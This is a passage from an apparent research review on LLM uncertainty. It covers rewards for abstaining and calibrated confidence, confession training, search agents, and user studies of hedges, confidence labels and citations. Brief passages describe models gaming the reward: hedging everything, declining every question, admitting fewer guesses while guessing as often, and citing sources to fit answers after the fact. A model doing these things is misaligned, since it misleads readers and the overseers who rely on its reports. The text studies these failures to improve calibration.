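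A model could also reach zero hallucinations under the new definition by hedging every sentence. Faithfulness rules this out, because hedging an answer the model would always repeat is as unfaithful as stating a doubtful answer without a hedge.

A less obvious weakness is that training can change the model's intrinsic uncertainty. As described earlier, rewarding only right answers can turn a model that divides its answers between 1931 and 1932 into one that always gives 1931, although the chance of error is still 40%. The second model may stop hedging and still count as perfectly faithful, because it always gives the same answer. Yona and colleagues list this loss of uncertainty during later training as an open problem. Until someone solves it, researchers who report a good faithfulness score should also report the number of confident errors.

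### Teaching with examples

The simplest way to train a model to say when it is unsure is to show it examples. A developer can ask the model many questions, replace its wrong answers with "I don't know", and train it on the resulting answers. Moon cites several studies in which such training taught models to decline questions beyond their knowledge or to state calibrated confidence.

The labels become outdated because they reflect what the model knew when the developer wrote them. Suppose the model did not know the bridge's date, so its example reads "I don't know". If it learns the date in a later round of training, the old example teaches it to deny knowing it. Conversely, training a model to state a fact it has not learned teaches it to sound sure without grounds. Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on new facts at first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised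 it. Yona and colleagues conclude that developers need examples that change as the model does, or a way to teach hedging without fixing which facts the model should hedge.

Examples can also teach a model to sound cautious without teaching it to recognize when it is unsure. It might learn to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, which would often look right. Moon trained a 7-billion-weight model, OLMo 3, on examples that stated a threshold and the correct decision for it. The model did not consistently follow thresholds absent from its training, and it stopped abstaining when Moon added one line to the prompt. A version trained on four thresholds instead of two answered less often as the threshold rose, but its decisions often did not match the rule behind its training examples.

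Researchers need more than a model's hedges to find out whether it draws on its internal state. Yona and colleagues mention three kinds of test: inserting a signal into the network and checking whether the model reports it, comparing a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it, and games in which a model gains by using its own confidence.

### Rewarding honest confidence

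Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels, because the software scores whatever the model currently answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) trains and tests models with a reward of 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for declining. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule multiplied by 1 − t so, as before, answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right exceeds t. According to the paper, the rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model estimates its chance of being right accurately.

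Results with rewards for abstaining are mixed:

- *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.
- Moon cites a study in which models trained with the threshold in the prompt still ignored its value. In another, a single model trained on many penalties responded only weakly to them, while separate models trained for one penalty each did well when the penalty was high.
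- Moon also cites a finding that such training can end with the model declining everything.

Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule could explain that last result. At t = 0.75, a model that is right 40% of the time averages −1.4 points per answer. It can immediately raise its score to 0 by declining every question, but once it never answers, it no longer gets any reward for being right.

A developer can instead have the model state its confidence as a number q and reward the whole range of thresholds together. Imagine that the model answers whenever q is above t, for every t between 0 and 1. With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the rewards of y − t add up to

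∫₀^q (y − t) dt = qy − q²/2 = −½(q − y)² + y/2.

The first term on the right is minus half the Brier score, and the second depends only on whether the answer was right. The Brier score is therefore an average of penalty scores over all thresholds. It is a proper scoring rule, which means a model gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. Moon notes that all proper scoring rules have this averaging structure.

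If the true chance of being right is p and the model states a confidence of q, the expected reward is qp − q²/2. For p = 0.6, the expected reward is 0.18 for stating 60%, 0.135 for stating 90%, and 0.10 for stating 100%. When q = p, the expected reward is p²/2, which rises with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The reward itself therefore creates no conflict between honest confidence and accuracy. Damani and colleagues (2025) trained models with rewards based on proper scoring rules in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which Kalai and colleagues cite among work on expressing degrees of uncertainty. Training may still run into the difficulty that Ma and colleagues described, in which weight updates that improve accuracy can work against those that improve calibration.

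These rewards all require someone to know the right answers. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) instead bases its reward on agreement among several of the model's own answers. The reward encourages the model to keep an answer when the others agree with it and discard it when they don't. Because the answers come from the model being trained, the reward stays up to date as the model changes. The method balanced helpfulness and truthfulness better than the alternatives tested, on both familiar and unfamiliar questions. But when the model makes the same error every time, its answers still agree, so the reward may strengthen the error.

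### Training models to confess

A model might also answer first and admit its faults afterwards. In the confession experiment mentioned earlier (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025), models learned to admit deliberate violations but not hallucinations. Yona and colleagues attribute this to the models having no internal record that they were wrong.

That explanation fits an honest mistake better than a guess. A model that has dated the bridge to 1931 with a confidence of 0.6 may be unable to tell whether the date is wrong, but on Yona and colleagues' account it could detect that it was unsure. Answering "Were you guessing?" requires only information about the model itself, not the knowledge of the world needed to answer "Was your answer false?" Failure on the question about falsehood would support their view that models can't separate truths from errors, but failure on the question about guessing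 would count against their claim that faithful uncertainty is within reach. Training and scoring admissions of error separately from admissions of guessing would show which ability a model lacks.

Developers also have to be careful about penalising a model for admitting to a guess. The model could get a higher reward by guessing just as often and admitting it less, so a drop in admitted guesses would not prove that it guessed less.

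### Uncertainty in agents that search

Kalai and colleagues argue that a model that can look facts up still needs to know what it doesn't know, because a search sometimes finds nothing, and a test that counts only right answers then rewards a guess as much as it would without search. Yona and colleagues add that an agent needs to judge its own uncertainty to decide when to search and what to believe.

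The decision to search is a matter of comparing costs. Suppose the model would be right with probability p if it answered at once and with probability r after a search, a wrong answer costs L points, and a search costs k. Searching is worthwhile when

(r − p) × (1 + L) > k.

If r = 0.95, L = 3 and k = 0.2, the agent should search whenever its confidence is below 90%. With no penalty for errors (L = 0), that threshold falls to 75%. An agent with no usable estimate of p has to search every time or follow a crude rule, such as searching for anything that looks like a date.

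Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which search agents used their tools far more than necessary. Ordinary tests miss this because they score only the final answer, so an agent that looks up the capital of France gets full marks. The researchers suggest marking agents down for searching for facts already in the model's knowledge and for relying on a source that conflicts with that knowledge, even if the final answer is right.

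Some small models may suit this work despite their low accuracy. At the launch of AA-Omniscience, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% of questions correctly, but it gave wrong answers to only 26% of the rest. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such a model could work well with search tools, because it tends to recognise the questions it should pass on.

Confidence also matters when a retrieved page disagrees with the model. Suppose the bridge opened in either 1931 or 1932, a page gives 1932, and pages of that kind are right 80% of the time. If the model was 90% sure of 1931, the chance of 1931 after reading the page is

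(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 69%,

so it should keep its answer and mention the conflict. If it was only 60% sure, the chance falls to 27%, and it should go with the page. A model that reports 90% in both cases would get the second one wrong. The calculation also assumes that the model and the page are independent sources, which fails if the model learned its date from a copy of the same page.

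When uncertainty triggers a search before the reader sees an answer, it can reduce the number of errors as well as label them. It doesn't catch confident mistakes. A model that is highly confident the bridge opened in 1932 won't look up the date, and it may discount a page that gives 1931. An agent that searched every time would catch some of these errors, but it would also make the needless searches that Yona and colleagues want to avoid.

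## How displayed confidence affects readers' trust and judgement

Confidence figures and hedges help only if readers respond to them. In most of the experiments below, people responded to displayed doubt. It is less clear whether they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or only changed how readily they accepted answers in general.

### What people take "85% confident" to mean

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, began with interviews. They showed eight regular chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, mock-ups of a phone conversation about a medicine's side effects, with a confidence indicator such as "85%" under an answer. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they understood the figure in different ways:

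- the chance that the answer is right
- the share of the answer that is accurate
- the share of the answer that comes from the cited source
- a sign that the system has already checked the answer

Several people switched between meanings within a single interview. Only the first meaning fits a calibrated confidence score. If a chatbot says with 85% confidence that the bridge dates from 1931, a reader who sees a 15% risk of error may look the date up, but one who thinks the system has already checked it has no reason to.

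Readers also interpret hedges in words in different ways. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 186 people who had seen a search engine hedge some of its answers why it had hedged. Most (102) thought it had been unable to answer those questions, for instance because it had found no information or conflicting information. Ten blamed the difficulty of the question. A few suspected motives such as avoiding liability or seeming thoughtful. A reader who thinks a hedge is there to avoid liability has little reason to doubt that answer more than any other.

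The exact phrase used to express confidence can greatly affect whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% on "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% on "I am sure it's" and 96% on "I am certain it's". Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases may be due to chance. The task was a simulated trivia game without real model answers, so people had little besides the phrase on which to base their decision.

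Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI chatbots at least once a month. Of these, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice, and 59% thought so for everyday information. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer, and people more often searched the web or looked at the sources. Nearly 95% checked answers some of the time, but only 14 of the 1,000 always did.

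### Confidence labels tested on 5,151 people

In a June 2025 experiment, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US chatbot users one screenshot each of a question and an answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others a wrong one, such as a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

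The researchers also varied what appeared with the answer. Some people saw "high confidence" or "low confidence", either as plain text or in a chat bubble. Others saw 85% or 30%, source icons alone, or source icons with a sentence that sounded sure or doubtful. A control group saw only the answer. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether the answer was right.

High-confidence indicators raised perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. Whether the answer was correct made the same difference, with wrong answers averaging 3.62 and correct ones 3.77, so participants were poor at spotting errors.

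The researchers assigned high and low confidence labels without regard to whether the answer was right, so the experiment can't show how much accurate labels would help. A rough estimate is possible because the label's effect did not differ detectably between right and wrong answers. If the effects of the label and of correctness simply add up, a right answer marked "high" would score about 0.3 points above a wrong answer marked "low", compared with 0.15 points without useful labels. That would double people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones on this measure, but the difference would still be small.

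The type of indicator mattered even less. Before people knew whether an answer was right, plain text labels produced the most trust and percentages the least, although most of the interviewees had preferred percentages because they seemed more exact. Once people knew, these differences disappeared. People trusted the medical answers less than the others at both stages.

Participants gave ratings and did not have to make a decision, such as choosing a dose. They could not open a source or search the web. Each person saw only one answer, so they could not learn from experience whether the indicators were reliable. People may pay more attention to the indicators when they have to act on the answer.

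### Hedged answers to medical questions

To measure decisions, Kim and colleagues gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023 and let them use any resources they liked. Most participants also saw answers attributed to a fictional search engine. These answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and were chosen so that half were wrong.

One group saw the AI's answers without hedges, and another saw no AI answers. For the other two groups, the researchers added a hedge to half of the answers, picked at random. One group's hedges were in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…"), and the other's were impersonal ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…").

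People who saw first-person hedges got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% for those who saw no hedges. They also agreed with the system less often (74.8% against 80.9%). People who saw impersonal hedges got 67.9% right, which was not a statistically clear improvement over no hedges. The group without AI answers did best, at 74.2%, but only because the system was wrong half the time, so this result does not show that people would be better off without a more accurate system.

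The table shows the share of questions people answered correctly, by whether the system's answer was correct and whether it was hedged.

| What people saw | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Answers without hedges (control group) | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group: answer without a hedge | 92.9% | 43.6% |
| First-person group: answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
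| Impersonal group: answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group: answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

In both groups, hedges helped people avoid wrong answers but also led them to reject some right ones. Because the hedges were random, people within each group did about equally well on hedged and unhedged answers.

The first-person group did much better than the control group, partly, it seems, because its members were also more careful with answers that had no hedge. When such an answer was wrong, they got the question right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the control group. Impersonal hedges had no such effect with unhedged answers (32.8%) but made more difference with hedged ones. People may therefore have treated first-person hedges partly as a general warning about the system, and impersonal ones more as information about a particular answer. This reading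 is tentative because the breakdown was exploratory and each group had fewer than 100 people.

If this is correct, it would matter a great deal whether the hedges are on the wrong answers. Suppose people respond as the impersonal group did, and half of the model's answers are wrong. With no hedges, people would get (94.8 + 32.8) / 2 = 63.8% right. Hedging only the wrong answers would raise this to 71.4%, and hedging only the right answers would lower it to 58.0%. Hedges based on real confidence scores would give a result between these two.

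### What models know and what readers think they know

Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random, so their study can't show what happens when the wording matches the model's confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) examined this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The 301 participants each read 40 answers with the models' explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

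The researchers compared these estimates with confidence scores computed from the models' token probabilities. The models' scores separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The estimates of people who read the ordinary explanations were only slightly better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.60. The explanations conveyed little of the useful information in the models' probabilities about which answers to doubt.

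People also overestimated how often the models were right. This may be partly because the researchers included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone used to a more accurate chatbot would naturally guess too high. Guessing too high would not explain the low AUROC, which depends only on how people ranked the answers.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, at three different lengths. Readers' confidence closely followed how sure the explanation sounded. It also rose with length, but longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations, typically about 60 to 115 words, and 0.57 for a bare sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

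Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model that words its answers to fit its confidence by keeping only the judgements in which the wording happened to match, such as an unsure explanation for an answer with low model confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. They report that the results did not depend much on the cut-offs they chose between low, medium and high confidence.

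Better judgements of the model did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer, and 82% of the time it matched the model's. When they chose a different option, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not improve their accuracy. They could tell an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to replace it with a better one.

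Participants in Kim and colleagues' study could search the web, which may be why hedges helped them answer more questions correctly. When the model hedged in the first person, the share of participants who reported relying on their own search rose from 23% to 34%. Readers who can't check an answer benefit from a hedge mainly when they can leave the question open or ask someone else.

### Marking the doubtful words

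A single confidence label on a long answer doesn't show which part to doubt. If a paragraph about a bridge gives an uncertain year and a well-known location, software could highlight only the year. Warren and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Do and colleagues in which highlighting text according to how factual it was made answers easier to check. The highlighting also increased trust, which is a benefit only if the answers are reliable.

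Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways to make people more careful on difficult questions, including some from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Highlighting uncertain words made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but also more likely to reject right ones, and they took longer. A disclaimer that stayed on the screen worked better on the LSAT questions and didn't significantly increase the time taken. People were also poor judges of their own decisions, and their confidence generally rose more when they had wrongly accepted or rejected the model's answer than when they had decided correctly.

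Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that highlighting words made people accept more answers. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw either a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram scoring the uncertainty of each reasoning step, or red shading on individual words based on their token probabilities.

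People who saw the shaded words agreed with the model 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for those who saw only the answers. They accepted more of the right answers (89% versus 83%) and more of the wrong ones (57% versus 52%). None of the three designs improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group.

The two studies used different questions and displays, so it is hard to know why the effects went in opposite directions. One possibility is that readers took the unshaded words as confirmed. In both studies, highlighting changed how readily people accepted answers overall, but neither result suggests that it made them much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

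The uncertainty scores may be partly to blame, since token probabilities also reflect doubt about wording. Villavicencio and colleagues also did not select answers for the quality of their scores, because they wanted to test the scores that current methods produce. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the code that programmers were likely to edit helped them finish faster, perhaps because the highlights marked places where they had something to do.

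People who saw the diagram of reasoning steps opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw only the answers, and they also searched the web less. Their accuracy did not clearly suffer, but they were relying on the model's own account of its uncertainty instead of outside evidence, which would be risky whenever the model is confidently wrong.

### From a highlight to a check

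In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that readers need help both spotting doubtful passages and deciding what to do about them. Their system marks doubtful words, sentences and longer passages, as well as pairs of statements that may conflict, and lists them with the most doubtful first. When the reader selects one, a card explains what might be wrong and suggests a next step, such as a web search or a follow-up question.

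Most of the marked text is ranked by a formula that uses signals such as token probabilities to estimate the chance that a piece of text is supported. Pieces with a low chance go near the top of the list. The researchers trained the formula on about 7,000 pieces of text from 150 answers, which a language model with web search had labelled as supported or not.

Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 each worked on two long answers, one with U-Lens and one with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The answers came from a small model, Qwen3-8B, and contained factual errors. Participants had to prepare the text for a teammate and could make only five checks, so they had to choose what to verify.

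| Result | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on text without an error (out of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements about the checked text | 62.5% | 72.5% |

People finished faster with U-Lens and wasted far fewer checks. The 10-point gain in correct judgements was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that people judged the evidence better once they had found the right place to look. They chose the system's main suggested action in 43 of 90 checks, so they didn't follow it blindly.

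The comparison changed several things at once, including the size of the marked text, the ranking, the explanations and the suggested actions, so it can't show which of them saved time or whether highlighting alone would have helped. The main measures also cover how well people used their five checks, not how many errors remained in the text they passed on.

Participants also worried about unmarked errors. Six said following the system's list could fragment their reading or draw attention away from the rest of the text. One said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". The model's confident mistakes are the most likely to go unmarked, and a reader who was equally suspicious of the whole text might have caught them.

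### Whether people prefer decisive answers

A company may hesitate to display doubt if users prefer a chatbot that sounds sure. Kim and colleagues found some evidence of this preference. People who saw first-person hedges were less inclined to use the system, averaging 2.91 on a five-point scale against 3.25 without hedges. One complained that it was "very non-committal". Impersonal hedges did not lower the average (3.36), so the wording of the doubt matters too. The system also hedged half of its answers regardless of whether they were right, and people might be more tolerant of hedges that were rarer and more accurate.

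Steyvers and colleagues hypothesize that models trained on people's choices between answers learn to write the long, detailed explanations that people like, which can sound more certain than they should. They did not test this hypothesis.

A counterargument is that a confident error damages trust more than a hedged one. Several people interviewed by Warren and colleagues said they would react badly if an answer marked "high confidence" turned out to be wrong. One said, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again." A wrong answer marked "low confidence" bothered them less, because they already knew it might be wrong.

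The experiment supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. When people learned whether the answer was right, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among those who had seen a high-confidence indicator and 0.41 among those who had seen a low one. The difference depended on whether the answer was right, and Warren and colleagues conclude that confident errors caused the sharpest falls. But high-confidence indicators had generally made people's first impressions more favourable, so their trust had further to fall. Suppose trust starts at 3.5 with a high label and 3.3 with a low one, and an error reduces both to 2.0. Trust falls further with the high label, but both readers end up equally distrustful. To show that a confident error does lasting extra damage, researchers would need to compare how much trust remains afterwards.

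The size of either harm also depends on how often people discover errors. Everyone in Warren and colleagues' experiment learned immediately whether the answer was right, while Kim and colleagues' participants got no such feedback as they worked. Ordinary users are somewhere in between, because they see every hedge, but a confident error reduces their trust in the company only if they notice it. People who rate an answer straight after reading it will therefore tend to favour decisive wording, even when it leads them into more mistakes.

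In Kim and colleagues' study, the people who saw first-person hedges were the least keen to use the system, yet they answered more questions correctly than the other groups that had its help. A developer who chose between the three versions by how much people wanted to use them would have rejected the one that helped most. People might come to value accurate hedges after seeing them prove right many times, but a single session is too short to find out.

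## How citations affect what readers check and believe

A citation, unlike a confidence label, gives readers a document to compare with the answer. Readers who make the comparison should accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. But readers may also treat a citation as a sign of credibility and never open it, in which case they will accept more answers, both right and wrong.

Here is an invented example of the second case. A model gives a reader 100 answers, of which 80 are right. Without citations, the reader accepts 70% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Citations raise both figures by 15 percentage points, although the reader opens none of them.

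| | Without citations | With citations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 56 | 68 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 10 | 13 |
| All answers accepted | 66 | 81 |
| Wrong answers as a share of those accepted | 15% | 16% |

The reader now trusts the model more, but is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones and believes three more wrong answers than before. The number of correct decisions (accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one) rises from 66 to 75 only because most of the answers are right. If half were wrong, it would stay at 60. An experiment therefore has to report results for right and wrong answers separately to show whether citations improve judgement.

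### Trust in citations that few people checked

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a GPT-4 chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, and others saw one or five numbered citations to web pages after each answer. For some of those who saw citations, the pages came from a search for material relevant to the answer. The rest saw random pages from other participants' questions. People saw a page's web address only when they held the mouse over its number.

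In Ding and colleagues' study, trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, though the difference between one and five was not statistically significant. In a regression, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and making them random lowered it by 0.27. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust. Their figures imply a gain of about 0.13 points over no citations, but they did not test that comparison directly.

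Noticing that the pages were irrelevant can't easily explain why people trusted random citations less. People checked the addresses for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, and anyone who didn't check saw the same kind of number in both groups. For checking to lower the average by 0.27, ratings of the checked answers would have had to fall by nearly 3 points, but those ratings averaged 7.55, which is far too high for such a fall. Some of the difference may be chance. The analysis treated all 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, which makes every result in the study look more certain than it is.

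People who did check random citations did not show this extra trust. Their average of 7.55 was not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. They did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less, even though an irrelevant source is a reason to distrust it. They may not have noticed that the sources were irrelevant, because "checking" here meant seeing an address, not reading the page.

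Across all answers with citations, trust was lower when people checked the citations. Ding and colleagues had predicted this on the theory that people monitor what they don't trust. The correlation fits that theory, but it can't show whether distrust led people to check or checking lowered their trust.

### Sources and explanations on right and wrong answers

Trust ratings don't show whether people believed the right answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues measured this directly in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They gave 308 US adults eight hard questions with two possible answers each, such as whether lungs or skin contain more water. Each question came with an answer from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both. The links led to real, relevant and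 mostly accurate pages.

The first two columns of figures show how often people answered correctly. The last column is a calculation of how often they would have done so if Theta had been right 90% of the time and they had reacted the same way.

| Shown with the answer | Theta right | Theta wrong | If Theta were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 72% |
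| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 69% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 74% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong, much as the citations did in the invented example. Sources made people follow right answers more often and wrong answers less often, so they worked at least partly as evidence. But people who had sources still followed wrong answers 68% of the time.

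Real chatbots nearly always explain their answers, so it is more realistic to compare an explanation alone with an explanation plus sources. Adding sources to an explanation raised people's accuracy from 17.2% to 23.1% when the chatbot's answer was wrong and from 78.2% to 79.9% when it was right. Sources without an explanation protected people best from errors, but if the model is usually right, people would do better with both.

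People also treated sources as a sign of credibility. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, sources raised people's confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Twenty-nine people wrote that they had rejected answers for lacking sources. Being suspicious of unsourced answers would not help users of a chatbot that cites something for every answer.

People opened at least one source in 26% of the cases where sources were available. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not and 19.5% when Theta gave no sources. Opening a source probably helped, but people who choose to click may also be more careful in general. Nearly two thirds of those who opened a source still gave the wrong answer, after spending about twice as long on the question.

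Contradictions within an explanation also helped people answer correctly, and people could notice them without clicking. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People answered correctly 30.3% of the time when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself and 16.7% when it did not. Because there were only three such questions, some of this gap may come from differences between the questions.

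Kim and colleagues had first watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Many assumed that ChatGPT's answers described how it had reached them. One said, "I would think of the citation itself as an explanation". Post-rationalization, in which a model cites a source to fit an answer it already had, would therefore mislead this person.

### How often people open sources

The best evidence from everyday use concerns Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above many search results. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025 for the Pew Research Center study *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. About 18% of searches produced an Overview. People clicked on a source cited in the Overview in about 1% of visits to pages that had one.

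That figure is somewhat too low, because the researchers counted only the first three cited links and only the next page each person visited. They also collected the Overviews in April, so some may have differed from what people originally saw. Even so, the true rate is unlikely to be high. People also clicked on ordinary search results in only 8% of visits with an Overview, compared with 15% without one, and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for the type of search. Leaving a source unopened isn't always a failure to check, since many searches have low stakes.

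People rarely opened sources even when their task was to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to assess answers from nine chatbots. The students opened references most often in ChatGPT, at a rate of about 12%, and hovered over them at a rate of about 22%. They still rated their satisfaction with most of the systems above 4 out of 5.

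| Setting | What counted as checking | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday Google searches (Chapekis and colleagues) | Clicking a cited source | 1% |
| Rating trust in answers to one's own questions (Ding and colleagues) | Holding the mouse over a citation | 10% |
| Judging the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers (Ouyang and Narechania) | Clicking a reference | 12% |
| Answering hard questions online (Kim and colleagues) | Clicking at least one source | 26% |
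| Answering questions while thinking aloud to a researcher (Kim and colleagues) | Clicking sources | 64% |

The studies differ in many ways, but readers checked citations least often in ordinary browsing and most often when a researcher was watching. Experiments therefore probably overstate how much people check in everyday life.

People also differ widely from the averages. In the online experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, while 45 opened one every time they could.

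Public collections of chatbot conversations don't record clicks, but they show how people reply. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to classify 489,283 exchanges. Of the replies to a claim or recommendation that people could check, 28.7% asked for support or disputed it. Many users are therefore willing to question a chatbot, but asking "Are you sure?" gets another answer from the same system, whereas opening a source provides outside evidence.

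In the same collections, 31.9% of the checkable answers appealed to research, experts, reports or some other authority, while only 1.33% contained a web address. A small manual check suggested that about a third of the detected appeals were false detections, which would lower the share to about 21%. Some links may also be missing from the saved conversations. The gap is still large, so readers are often told that a claim has support without getting a link to check it.

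### What people say they do

People say they check much more than the measured rates suggest. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT. Of these, 38% said they always verified its output, 51% selectively and 11% never. Hardly anyone in Warren and colleagues' US survey said they always checked.

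The two surveys reached different groups. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email. Their questionnaire included an example of a hallucination, which may have made people want to appear careful. Some participants said they verified everything but also relied on ChatGPT's summaries without checking them. Ryser and colleagues also cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it.

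People can verify a chatbot's answer by searching the web or from their own knowledge, without opening any of its sources, so click rates don't count all the checking that people report. But this is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the 38% who say they always verify and the click rate of 1%.

When Ryser and colleagues asked what would reduce hallucinations, 20% of respondents suggested that models should cite their sources consistently. Respondents had to think of this themselves, so the share who would welcome citations is probably higher. People can reasonably want citations that they seldom open, because a link is useful on the few occasions when an answer matters. But some people may mainly want reassurance. One participant did not verify answers simply because they believed that sources existed: "I trust that the information was taken from valid Google sources".

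The people most at risk of believing a chatbot's errors may also be the least likely to check its answers. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that participants who already trusted chatbots were less likely to compare an answer with other sources. Knowing more about chatbots did not make people check more often, but it did make them more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Teaching people how chatbots work might help them judge evidence better without making them look for it more often.

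### Making evidence quicker to check

A link to a long document leaves the reader to find the relevant sentence. Software can instead show the passages most likely to contain it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of evidence by asking 162 people to judge 15 AI-generated answers about three news articles on wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw three passages from it chosen by keyword search, and a third saw another AI's explanation of the answer.

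The last two columns of the table are calculated from the study's overall rates of acceptance and accuracy, so they are approximate.

| Evidence | Time per correct judgement | Correct judgements | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 91% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 84% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 98% | 60% |

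The passages cut the time by more than a quarter. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but they made very different errors. People who saw AI explanations accepted about 60% of the wrong answers, and their accuracy stayed high only because most answers were right. The researchers had told the AI to justify every answer, even the wrong ones, so a neutral explanation might do less harm.

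Short passages can also leave out information the reader needs. For answers that summarised or combined several facts, people were somewhat more accurate with the full article than with the passages, but the difference was not statistically significant. People with passages also rejected more correct answers, perhaps because the passages did not contain enough to confirm them.

Irons and colleagues excluded people who did not open the evidence, so their results show how well each kind of evidence works for people who open it, but not how many people would open it.

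The wording of the answer also affects how long checking takes. Suppose an archive's web page states that a bridge "opened to traffic in May 1931". A reader can easily match an answer that quotes those words with the page. If the answer says that vehicles first crossed the bridge in May 1931, the reader has to decide whether the two statements mean the same thing. If it says that the bridge was eight years old when the Second World War began, the reader also has to know when the war started and do some arithmetic. This version may still be the most useful to someone writing about the war.

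Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, measured this trade-off. They produced answers to the same questions in five styles:

- extracts from the sources, much like search results
- a connected answer made mostly of direct quotations
- a paraphrase with the same information as the quotations
- a freer answer that could shorten the material and draw conclusions from it, but add nothing
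- an answer that could also add claims without a source

The researchers made the last three by having GPT-4 rewrite the version with quotations, so differences in the underlying sources could not explain the results. They also tested Google's Gemini and a system in which GPT-4 answered and software then added citations.

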